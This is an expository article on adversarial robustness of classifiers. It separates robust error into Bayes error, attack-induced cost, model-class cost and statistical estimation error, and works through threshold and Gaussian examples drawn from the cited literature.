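# Finite training data and adversarial attacks: separating statistical error from attack-induced error in classifiers

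## Standard error, robust error and the attacker's perturbations

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "truck" to a photograph. In machine learning, a program builds this rule from labeled examples. The resulting classifier can label new inputs very accurately and still fail when someone makes small, deliberate changes to them. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and whoever makes them is the attacker. Researchers first studied this problem in spam filters and malware detectors, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) recount in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, and later found it in image classifiers, voice recognition and question answering.

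Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a neural network to withstand adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 87.3% of ordinary test photographs, but only 45.8% when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. These results don't show why the attack succeeded. The training set may have been too small to single out a robust rule, in which case more photographs would help, or an attacker with that much freedom may defeat every possible rule, in which case no number of photographs would. Telling these cases apart requires first defining what counts as an error and what the attacker may do.

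### Two kinds of error

The learner starts from a training sample of $n$ labelled examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. Each is an independent draw from a distribution $P$ that the learner never sees directly. The standard error of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution:

$$\mathrm{err}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

Someone who knew $P$ could construct the classifier with the lowest standard error without a training sample. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label 1. In the notation of *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026), the Bayes classifier predicts 1 where $\eta(x)\ge 1/2$ and 0 elsewhere. Where $\eta(x)=0.9$, it still errs one time in ten, and no other rule errs less often there. Its standard error, called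 the Bayes error, is the lowest any classifier can reach.

To bring in the attacker, one specifies a perturbation set for each input, usually all points within a distance $r$ of it:

$$B_r(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le r\}.$$

The number $r$ is the attack radius. Most experiments on images measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), while Zhang and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean distance. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, allow any perturbation sets that the learner knows in advance. The ball is used mainly for convenience. It can exclude changes that people wouldn't notice, such as a slight rotation that changes many pixel values by a lot.

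The robust error is the probability that at least one allowed perturbation of a fresh example fools the classifier:

$$\mathrm{err}_r(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\exists\, x'\in B_r(x):\ f(x')\neq y\big].$$

At $r=0$ the robust error equals the standard error. It never decreases as $r$ grows, and it is never below the standard error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. In this formula, the attacker chooses $x'$ after seeing the classifier, the input and the correct label.

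The label $y$ in the formula is that of the original input, even if the attacker has moved the input across a true boundary between the classes. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, contrast this with a definition that compares the prediction with the true label at the moved point. A classifier that is right everywhere has zero robust error at every radius under that definition, but it can have positive robust error under the usual one, because some inputs may lie within $r$ of the true boundary. A large robust error may therefore reflect too large a radius rather than a defect in the classifier.

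Pydi and Jog's paper includes a pair of classes whose inputs are points on a line. Every class 1 example sits at 0, the class 0 examples are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the two classes are equally common. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 at the point 0 and 0 everywhere else, and its standard error is zero. If an attacker can move points by up to $r=1/4$, this classifier can be made to misclassify all of class 1, whose examples can be moved off 0, and the quarter of class 0 that is close enough to be moved to 0. Its robust error is therefore $1/2+1/8=5/8$, which is worse than random guessing. A classifier that predicts 1 at every point up to $1/4$ has a higher standard error, $1/8$, but its robust error is only $1/4$, the lowest possible according to Pydi and Jog's formula for the optimum. The calculation involves no training sample, so the error comes from the attacker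 alone.

### How attackers search and how learners train

For a neural network nobody can check every point of $B_r(x)$, so in experiments an algorithm searches the ball for a point that fools the network. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses a loss function $L$, a graded measure of how badly the network does on an example, because a bare count of mistakes gives no slope to follow. The attack starts at a random point of the ball and repeats the update

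$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B_r(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack shifts every pixel by a step $\lambda$ in the direction that raises it. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the ball, which for the $\ell_\infty$ norm just means clipping any pixel that is more than $r$ from its original value. Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 when training their CIFAR-10 network with $r=8$, and 20 steps in the hardest test. A cruder attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $r$.

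PGD can show that a harmful perturbation exists, but it can't rule one out. Measured robust error is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error, and a longer search can raise it. Mądry and colleagues tested the same robust network twice on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its measured robust error was 6.8% when PGD took 40 steps from a single starting point, and 10.7% when it took 100 steps from 20 starting points. To see how much more a longer search might find, they restarted PGD 100,000 times on a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated and far more harmful points might exist.

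Adversarial training turns the same search into a defence. The learner looks for the classifier whose loss is smallest after the attacker has done its worst to each training example:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in B_r(x_i)} L(f,x',y_i).$$

In practice, the program takes a small batch of examples, runs PGD on each one against the current network, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed versions, and moves on to the next batch. Each example gets a new perturbation every time it is reused. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this adjustment reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the worst one possible. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks. Their evidence that the method works anyway is that the loss on attacked training examples fell steadily in their experiments.

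Theorists usually study an idealized learner, the robust empirical risk minimizer, which picks from a fixed class of classifiers one with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat it as the formal version of adversarial training. This is a considerable idealization because it assumes a perfect attack on every training example and a perfect fit to the resulting examples.

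### Perturbations as a shift in the distribution

After an attacker perturbs the test inputs, they no longer follow the distribution $P$. One can therefore describe an attack as a distribution shift, in two ways that differ considerably in strength.

In the first, the attacker moves each test point separately. The matching notion of distance between distributions is the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance. Picture a distribution as a heap of sand. Two heaps lie within $r$ of each other if one can reshape the first into the second without carrying any grain further than $r$. Formally,

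$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\|x-x'\|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the couplings of $\mu$ and $\nu$, that is, the plans for carrying one heap onto the other, and the essential supremum is the longest trip in the plan, ignoring trips of probability zero. Pydi and Jog prove that the worst loss an attacker can cause by moving each point up to $r$ equals the worst loss over all distributions in which each class lies within $r$ of its original in this distance.

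The proof runs in both directions. Any rule for moving points produces a new distribution for each class, and since no point moves further than $r$, that distribution lies within $r$ of the old one. Conversely, any distribution within $r$ comes with a plan for carrying the old distribution to it, which can be read as a (possibly random) instruction for where to send each point. There is a technical question about whether the worst move depends on $x$ in a mathematically well-behaved way, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) works through the conditions under which the competing definitions agree. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a short proof for losses that take finitely many values, including the plain count of mistakes.

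The subscript $\infty$ matters, because it limits every trip and not just the average trip. Return to the two classes on the line, again with a budget of $1/4$. An attacker bound only by the average distance can halve the position of every class 0 point and spread class 1 evenly from 0 to $1/2$. Both moves cost $1/4$ on average, the two classes now coincide, and every classifier is wrong half the time. Against the attacker who may move no point further than $1/4$, the best classifier was wrong only a quarter of the time. (Pydi and Jog make this comparison at a budget of $3/4$ and give $3/8$ for the pointwise attacker. That seems to be a slip: at so large a radius their own formula gives $1/2$ for both.)

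The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) connects the same equality to adversarial training. If the original distribution is the training sample itself, with weight $1/n$ on each example, then adversarial training minimizes the worst loss over all distributions within $r$ of the sample. All inputs in those distributions lie within $r$ of a training input. The true distribution generally includes inputs farther away, and if its inputs are unbounded, as Gaussian ones are, it lies outside this set at every radius, a point that Pydi and Jog take from earlier work by Bertsimas and colleagues. So a perfect result on the attacked training set does not guarantee good performance on fresh examples, even unattacked ones, because the radius $r$ accounts for the attacker's changes to an input but not for inputs that a small sample missed.

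In the second kind of shift, the attacker moves a whole class by one common vector. Schmidt and colleagues describe it for a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own mean. The attacker displaces the mean by a vector no larger than $r$ and cannot perturb examples individually. The pointwise attacker is at least as strong, since it can choose the same move for every point, and it is often strictly stronger. In the one-dimensional example, a common shift of class 1 still makes the Bayes classifier misclassify that whole class, but a common shift of class 0 lands on the single point 0 with probability zero, so the error is $1/2$ instead of $5/8$. For a linear classifier, the two attackers cause the same error because the most damaging move is straight toward the boundary, and that direction is the same for every member of a class.

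Neural networks are not linear, and for them the gap can be wide. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced a close relative of the class-wide shift, the universal perturbation, which is one fixed vector that fools a classifier on most inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) added a single vector with $r=8$ to all CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinarily trained network fell from 95.2% to 9.2% accuracy. A network trained with PGD fell only from 87.25% to 86.1%, whereas Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network dropped to 45.8% at the same radius when the attacker could perturb each image separately. Giving each class its own vector helps the attacker somewhat. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 20.9% with one vector for all classes,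 and to around 10% or less on every class with ten separate vectors. They add that an attacker would need to know each image's true class to use the second attack in practice. Resistance to a common shift is thus poor evidence of resistance to pointwise attack, but an impossibility result for the common shift also holds for the stronger, pointwise attacker.

### Clean training data and the sources of robust error

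In all of these definitions, the attacker changes only test inputs, and the training sample is drawn from $P$ without tampering. Robust statistics studies the separate problem of an attacker who plants false examples in the training data, which Schmidt and colleagues set aside as not directly relevant to their own. Adversarial training is consistent with these definitions because the learner, not the attacker, perturbs the clean training examples.

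The CIFAR-10 network's robust error of 54.2% could have several sources. Some labels may be noisy, so even the Bayes classifier would get some wrong. The attacker also adds error that remains when $P$ is fully known, as with the two classes on the line. Zhang and colleagues call this error irreducible and separate it from a statistical term that shrinks as $n$ grows. The model class may also be too narrow to contain a robust rule. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training of such networks could produce an accurate classifier. Finally, the class may contain a robust rule, but the learner may have seen too few examples to find it. Schmidt and colleagues prove that achieving low robust error can require many more examples than achieving low standard error.

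Optimization can also fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks at a large radius against the one-step FGSM attack, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. More training images would presumably not have helped, since the training procedure never produced the perturbations that fooled the networks.

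## Splitting robust error into statistical and attack-induced parts

Robust error can be written as a sum in which each of these sources has its own term. Let $\mathrm{err}^*$ be the Bayes error and $\mathrm{err}_r^*$ the optimal robust error, the lowest robust error of any classifier at radius $r$. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of classifiers the learner can choose from, such as all networks with one architecture, and $\hat f$ the classifier it ends up with. Then

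$$\mathrm{err}_r(\hat f)=\underbrace{\mathrm{err}^*}_{\text{Bayes error}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{err}_r^*-\mathrm{err}^*}_{\text{unavoidable attack cost}}+\underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathrm{err}_r(f)-\mathrm{err}_r^*}_{\text{cost of the model class}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{err}_r(\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathrm{err}_r(f)}_{\text{estimation and optimization error}}.$$

Everything on the right cancels except $\mathrm{err}_r(\hat f)$, so the equation holds for any learner and any distribution. None of the terms can be negative. For example, the attack-induced error can't be, because every classifier's robust error is at least its standard error, which is at least the Bayes error. The error due to the model class and the estimation and optimization error add up to the excess robust error.

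The Bayes error and the attack cost depend only on $P$ and $r$, so they do not change with $n$. The cost of the model class is also fixed for a given class, though more data can make it practical to use a richer one. Estimation error shrinks as $n$ grows, provided that the learner is trained for low robust error. A learner trained for low standard error may approach the Bayes classifier instead. For the two classes on the line at $r=1/4$, more data would not remove its excess robust error of $3/8$. Optimization error depends on the training procedure, and more data need not reduce it.

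### What the theorems bound

Theorems about adversarial training usually bound an average loss on attacked examples instead of the robust error itself. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, show how estimation and optimization combine in that setting. Let $R$ be the average attacked loss under $P$ and $R_S$ the average on the training sample. The learner arrives at parameters $\hat\theta$, while $\bar\theta$ would do best on the sample and $\theta^*$ would do best under $P$. Then

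$$R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta^*)=\underbrace{R(\hat\theta)-R_S(\hat\theta)}_{\text{generalization gap}}+\underbrace{R_S(\hat\theta)-R_S(\bar\theta)}_{\text{optimization error}}+\underbrace{R_S(\bar\theta)-R_S(\theta^*)}_{\le 0}+\underbrace{R_S(\theta^*)-R(\theta^*)}_{0\text{ on average}}.$$

The difference $R_S(\bar\theta)-R_S(\theta^*)$ can't be positive because $\bar\theta$ minimizes $R_S$. The final difference averages to zero over training samples because $\theta^*$ doesn't depend on the sample. So the expected excess over the best parameters is at most the expected generalization gap plus the expected optimization error.

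For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each example or small batch, Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected gap is at most

$$L\Big(2L_z r+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)A$$

when the loss is convex in the parameters. Here $A$ is the sum of all the step sizes, $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and $L_z$ limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. The part with $L_z r$ does not contain $n$. It would be easy to take it for the attack cost, since it grows with $r$ and no amount of data removes it. But the attack cost has already dropped out of this calculation, which compares $\hat\theta$ with parameters that are themselves optimal under attack.

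A better training algorithm can avoid the leftover. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) analyses an algorithm called ME-$\mathcal A$ whose excess is of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the convex case if it stops at the right time. This matches a classical lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on the order in general. The term in $r$ therefore comes from SGD and its analysis, at least for convex losses. The result doesn't settle what happens for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

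Bounds that include the error from a limited model class need the class to grow. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) bounds an adversarially trained network's loss under attack using terms that shrink as the network gets wider and terms that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. With suitable settings, all these terms become small and the loss comes arbitrarily close to the optimum under attack.

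*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) treats the case where the ideal function is smooth but is not itself a neural network. The paper bounds the excess risk by a generalization error plus an approximation error, and chooses the network's size to balance the two. The part of the bound that doesn't involve the attack shrinks like $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $\alpha$ measures smoothness. With $d=10$ and $\alpha=1$ the exponent is $-1/23$, so halving this part of the bound takes about 8.4 million ($2^{23}$) times as many examples, ignoring the logarithmic factor. The actual error may shrink faster, since this is an upper bound, but an error can shrink as $n$ grows and still remain with any realistic amount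 of data.

Their bound for classification also has a separate term proportional to $r$, with no factor that shrinks as $n$ grows. As with SGD, this shows only that the proof doesn't establish a bound on the excess below that level. Zhang, Peng and Yang add that the bound requires $\eta(x)$ to stay a fixed distance away from $1/2$ everywhere, which rules out any $\eta(x)$ that crosses $1/2$ continuously.

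### Standard error plus a boundary term

A simpler split needs no knowledge of the optimum. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the robust error of any classifier as

$$\mathrm{err}_r(f)=\mathrm{err}(f)+\underbrace{\Pr\big[f(X)=Y,\ \exists\,x'\in B_r(X):\ f(x')\neq f(X)\big]}_{\text{boundary term}}.$$

If the classifier already mislabels an example, the attacker can leave it unchanged. If the classifier labels it correctly, the attacker needs an allowed perturbation that changes the prediction. These cases don't overlap, and together they cover every robust error, which proves the formula.

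The split was designed for building defences. TRADES, the training method in the same paper, minimizes a loss on the clean examples plus a weighted penalty for predictions that change within the ball. The theory concerns the full distribution, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues leave the extension to finite samples for later work, so their split was not meant to separate the effect of limited data from the effect of the attacker's power.

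It is tempting to read it that way all the same, with the standard error as the learner's share and the boundary term as the attacker's. Subtracting the optimal errors from the learned ones shows what the boundary term really contains:

$$\mathrm{err}_r(f)-\mathrm{err}(f)=\underbrace{\big(\mathrm{err}_r^*-\mathrm{err}^*\big)}_{\text{attack cost}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathrm{err}_r(f)-\mathrm{err}_r^*\big)}_{\text{excess robust error}}-\underbrace{\big(\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}^*\big)}_{\text{excess standard error}}.$$

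The boundary term equals the attack cost only when the two excesses are equal. The measured boundary term for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is 41.5 percentage points, but the attack cost could be larger or much smaller.

An example from Zhang, Xing and colleagues shows the mismatch without any training data. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which they divide into stripes of width $r$ with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier gets every clean input right, but the attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its boundary term and robust error are both 1. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, attacked or not, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The attack therefore raises the lowest possible error from 0 to $1/2$, which is half of the Bayes classifier's boundary term. The other half comes from using a classifier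 that is ideal for clean inputs but poor under attack.

### A threshold that misses by $s$

We can compute every term by hand for a single threshold. Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let the true label be 1 when $X\ge 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. The learner is restricted to threshold rules and places the threshold at $1/2+s$, with $s\ge 0$. Assume that $r\le 1/4$ and $1/2+s+r\le 1$, so that the ends of the interval don't affect the calculation. The standard error is $s$, since the learned rule mislabels exactly the inputs between the two thresholds.

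An attacker can make the rule mislabel an input from class 1 if moving it left by up to $r$ takes it below $1/2+s$. That covers the inputs from $1/2$ to $1/2+s+r$, a stretch of length $s+r$. For class 0 the attacker must move an input right until it reaches $1/2+s$. This works from $1/2+s-r$ up to $1/2$, a stretch of length $r-s$ if $s\le r$ and empty otherwise. Adding the lengths gives

$$\mathrm{err}_r=\begin{cases}2r, & s\le r,\\ r+s, & s>r.\end{cases}$$

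No classifier can have a robust error below $2r$. Each input $x$ between $1/2-2r$ and $1/2$ can be paired with $x+2r$, which has a different label. The attacker can move both inputs to the midpoint $x+r$. Whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of them, so the pairs contribute at least $2r$ to its robust error. Since the Bayes error is zero, the attack-induced error is also $2r$.

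At $r=0.05$ the attack cost is 0.10. A threshold that misses by $s=0.02$ has a standard error of 0.02 and a robust error of 0.10. Its excess robust error is zero because the shift exposes more of class 1 to attack but protects an equal amount of class 0. Robust minus standard error is 0.08, which understates the attack cost. With $s=0.12$ the standard error is 0.12, the robust error is 0.17 and the excess is 0.07. Robust minus standard error falls to 0.05, although the attack cost is still 0.10, because the worse classifier already misclassifies many of the inputs that an attacker could have caused it to get wrong.

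A badly estimated boundary can also enlarge the boundary term. Suppose the threshold stays at exactly $1/2$, but the learned rule gives the wrong label on three intervals of width 0.001, around 0.15, 0.35 and 0.75. These intervals add only 0.003 to the standard error, but the attacker can move any input within 0.05 of an interval into it, so each one adds 0.10 to the boundary term. Robust minus standard error is then 0.40, four times what it would be without these intervals.

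| Learned rule, $r=0.05$ | Standard error | Robust error | Robust minus standard | Attack cost | Excess robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Threshold at 0.50, three specks | 0.003 | 0.403 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.303 |

The robust generalization gap doesn't isolate the estimation error either. If we draw five training examples from this distribution, the probability that none lies between 0.45 and 0.55 is $0.9^5$, about 59%. In that case, a threshold at $1/2$ has a robust error of zero on the training sample and 0.10 on fresh examples. The gap is therefore 0.10, even though more data could not improve the classifier.

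### Bounding the total from both sides

Zhang, Peng and Yang replace the boundary term with a quantity that ignores labels. For a classifier $f$, let

$$B_r(f)=\Pr\big[\exists\,x'\in B_r(X):\ f(x')\neq f(X)\big]$$

be the probability that an allowed perturbation changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. They call it the boundary susceptibility probability. For a given classifier it depends only on how the inputs are distributed, so one could estimate it from unlabelled examples. Write $\mathcal E_r(f)=\mathrm{err}_r(f)-\mathrm{err}^*$ for the robust error above the Bayes error, and $\mathcal E_0(f)$ for the same quantity with no attack. Their Theorem 2.1 holds for two labels and any distribution:

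$$\tfrac12\big\{\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)\big\}\ \le\ \mathcal E_r(f)\ \le\ \mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f).$$

The proof treats one input $x$ at a time. Let $\Delta=|\eta(x)-1/2|$, so that the Bayes classifier errs at $x$ with probability $1/2-\Delta$. Let $a$ be the contribution of $x$ to $\mathcal E_0(f)$, which is $2\Delta$ if $f$ disagrees with the Bayes classifier at $x$ and zero otherwise.

Suppose first that $f$ gives the same label throughout the ball around $x$. Then the attacker cannot change the predicted label. The point $x$ contributes nothing to $B_r(f)$ and $a$ to $\mathcal E_r(f)$, so both inequalities hold.

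Now suppose $f$ gives both labels somewhere in the ball. The attacker wins whatever the true label is, so the probability of a robust error is 1. The contribution to $\mathcal E_r(f)$ is $1-(1/2-\Delta)=1/2+\Delta$, and the contribution to $\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)$ is $a+1$. Since $\Delta\le 1/2$, we have $1/2+\Delta\le 1\le a+1$. Since $a\le 2\Delta$, we also have $(a+1)/2\le 1/2+\Delta$. Averaging over $x$ finishes the proof.

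The factor of one half arises because $B_r(f)$ includes inputs whose prediction a perturbation can flip but that the classifier already gets wrong, while the boundary term excludes them. If both labels are equally likely near the boundary, these are half of the inputs there. For the threshold at 0.62, $\mathcal E_0=0.12$ and $B_r=0.10$, so by the theorem the robust error is between 0.11 and 0.22. Its actual value is 0.17.

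The theorem is useful for proofs because bounding $\mathcal E_0(f)$ and $B_r(f)$ separately is easier than bounding the robust error directly, and Zhang, Peng and Yang use it to derive the best possible rates in $n$ and $r$. But $\mathcal E_r(f)$ is the sum of the attack cost and the excess robust error, and $B_r(f)$ contains some of each. Their bound for a learned classifier shows this. The classifier divides the input space into cells, fits a polynomial to the 0 and 1 labels in each cell, and predicts 1 where the polynomial is at least $1/2$. The bound on its susceptibility includes the sampling noise within a cell, which grows as the number of training points per cell falls.

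They also ran a simulation in which only the method for choosing the cell size varied. Each run had 400 examples with one input coordinate, and the probability of label 1 was nearly flat around the true boundary. One version picked the cell size with the fewest ordinary errors on held-out examples, and the other picked the one with the fewest robust errors. As the radius grew towards 0.08, $B_r$ rose sharply under ordinary selection and stayed much lower under robust selection, which lowered standard accuracy only slightly. The distribution and the attacker were the same for both versions, so the difference in $B_r$ can't be part of the attack-induced error.

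### Averaging over training sets

Statisticians have a standard way to isolate the effect of a particular sample, which is to imagine drawing many training sets and to ask how much the predictions vary. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extend this to attacked inputs. Let $f_S$ be the network trained on a sample $S$, with its outputs read as class probabilities, and let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation of the test input $x$ that hurts that particular network most. Let $\bar f(x,y)$ be the average of $f_S(x+\delta_S)$ over training samples. For squared loss,

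$$\mathbb E\,\|f_S(x+\delta_S)-y\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\|\bar f(x,y)-y\|^2}_{\text{adversarial bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\|f_S(x+\delta_S)-\bar f(x,y)\|^2}_{\text{adversarial variance}}.$$

The variance measures how much the attacked prediction depends on which $n$ examples are in the training set. The bias is the error of the average prediction at that sample size. Because each network is attacked with its own worst perturbation, the average combines predictions made at different points around $x$.

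To estimate bias and variance, Yu and colleagues split the training set into disjoint parts, trained a network adversarially on each part, and attacked each network separately on the same test images. The spread of the attacked predictions gives the variance, and the average attacked loss minus the variance gives the bias. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial variance was small compared with the bias at the attack radii they tried. One might conclude that more data would barely help and that the attack causes the rest of the error.

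The threshold example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose every training set of a given size leads the learner to put the threshold at 0.62. The variance is zero and the bias is 0.17, which includes the excess of 0.07 that a larger sample might remove. Suppose instead that half of the training sets lead to a threshold of 0.52 and half to 0.48. Both thresholds have the optimal robust error of 0.10, so there is no excess. But the attacker can flip inputs between 0.43 and 0.47, and between 0.53 and 0.57, under only one threshold. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the average attacked prediction for these inputs is $1/2$, and they contribute 0.02 to the variance and 0.02 to the bias. Inputs between 0.47 and 0.53 are misclassified under attack with both thresholds and add 0.06 to the bias. The variance is therefore positive even though both thresholds have the same robust error, and the bias of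 0.08 is below the attack-induced error of 0.10.

The experiments also support this. The attack cost has one value for a fixed attack radius, but Yu and colleagues found that the adversarial bias changed with the radius used in training. Adding unlabelled images lowered both the bias and the variance, so part of the bias came from having too little data. When the data are split into two disjoint parts, each network trains on half of the examples, so the estimates describe a learner with $n/2$ examples. PGD may also miss the worst perturbation, and squared loss on probabilities does not measure how many mistakes the classifier makes.

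Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, restate the split for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize in training. If $y$ is the true distribution over labels and $\hat y$ the attacked prediction, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[H(y)\big]}_{\text{intrinsic noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar y)\big]}_{\text{adversarial bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]}_{\text{adversarial variance}}.$$

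Here $H$ is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average prediction $\bar y$ is a geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. Cross-entropy is linear in $\log\hat y$, so averaging the logarithms makes the terms of the decomposition add up. The intrinsic noise plays a role similar to the Bayes error, but it is zero whenever the data set gives each image one definite label. Any real ambiguity in the labels is then counted in the bias, along with the error caused by the attack.

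Lee and Chung study distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger, robust "teacher". They trained students on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and attack radius, changing only the teacher. Across four teachers, the adversarial variance ranged from 0.0059 to 0.3058. The student with the lowest variance lost 0.15 percentage points of robust test accuracy between its best and last points in training, while the one with the highest lost 7.01. When Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true labels into one teacher's outputs, the variance rose steadily. They conclude that overconfident teachers raise the variance and that high variance causes the overfitting. The mixing experiment supports the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weaker, since sharper labels could cause both the variance and the overfitting. Variance depends on the training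 method as well as the number of examples, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the training set is too small.

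## Why few samples make an accurate classifier easy to attack: the Gaussian model

To see how much robust error comes from a small sample, it helps to have a distribution so simple that we can work out both the ideal classifier and the learned one. Schmidt and colleagues proposed such a model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x=y\mu+\sigma g,$$

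where $\mu$ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know and $g$ is a list of $d$ independent standard Gaussian variables. The classes are therefore two round clouds of the same size, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Schmidt and colleagues give $\mu$ the length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise level $\sigma$ determines how much the clouds overlap. The attacker may change every coordinate of a test input by up to $r$.

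### The error of a linear classifier

A linear classifier has one weight per coordinate. It predicts $+1$ if the weighted sum $\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, so it is right when $y\langle w,x\rangle>0$. In the Gaussian model this quantity is itself Gaussian, with mean $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. Let $\bar\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. Then

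$$\mathrm{err}(w)=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

The attacker wants to make $y\langle w,x\rangle$ as small as possible. The best way is to push every coordinate by the full $r$ against the sign of its weight. Coordinate $i$ then lowers the sum by $r|w_i|$, and all of them together lower it by $r\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Hence

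$$\mathrm{err}_r(w)=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu\rangle-r\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives the same formula for Gaussian clouds of any shape and for other ways of measuring the perturbation.

The obvious way to learn $w$ is to multiply each training input by its label, which centres both classes on $\mu$, and take the average:

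$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g'.$$

Here $g'$ is again a list of standard Gaussian variables. Of the two sums in the robust error, the positive and negative errors from sampling noise mostly cancel in $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ but can't cancel in $\|w\|_1$, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. A weight that is mostly noise does little harm on clean inputs, but it gives the attacker one more coordinate to push on.

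### One, two and four training examples

Take $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and $r=0.25$, and let every coordinate of $\mu$ equal 1. With $s=\sigma/\sqrt n$, each learned weight is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $s$, and its average absolute size is

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-1/(2s^2)}+1-2\bar\Phi(1/s).$$

With one training example this comes to 4.07, although the true weights are all 1. So $r\|w\|_1$ is about 10,172 and $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ is about 10,000, which means the attacker can push the average example slightly past the boundary. The table uses typical values of the three sums, with $\langle w,\mu\rangle=10{,}000$ throughout.

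| Training examples | $\lVert w\rVert_2$ | $r\lVert w\rVert_1$ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 10,172 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 367 | 7,333 | 0.000003% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 269 | 5,380 | practically 0 | 0.03% |
| $\mu$ known | 100 | 2,500 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Results from individual training sets vary around these values. With one training example, one standard deviation either way gives a robust error of about 45% or 60%.

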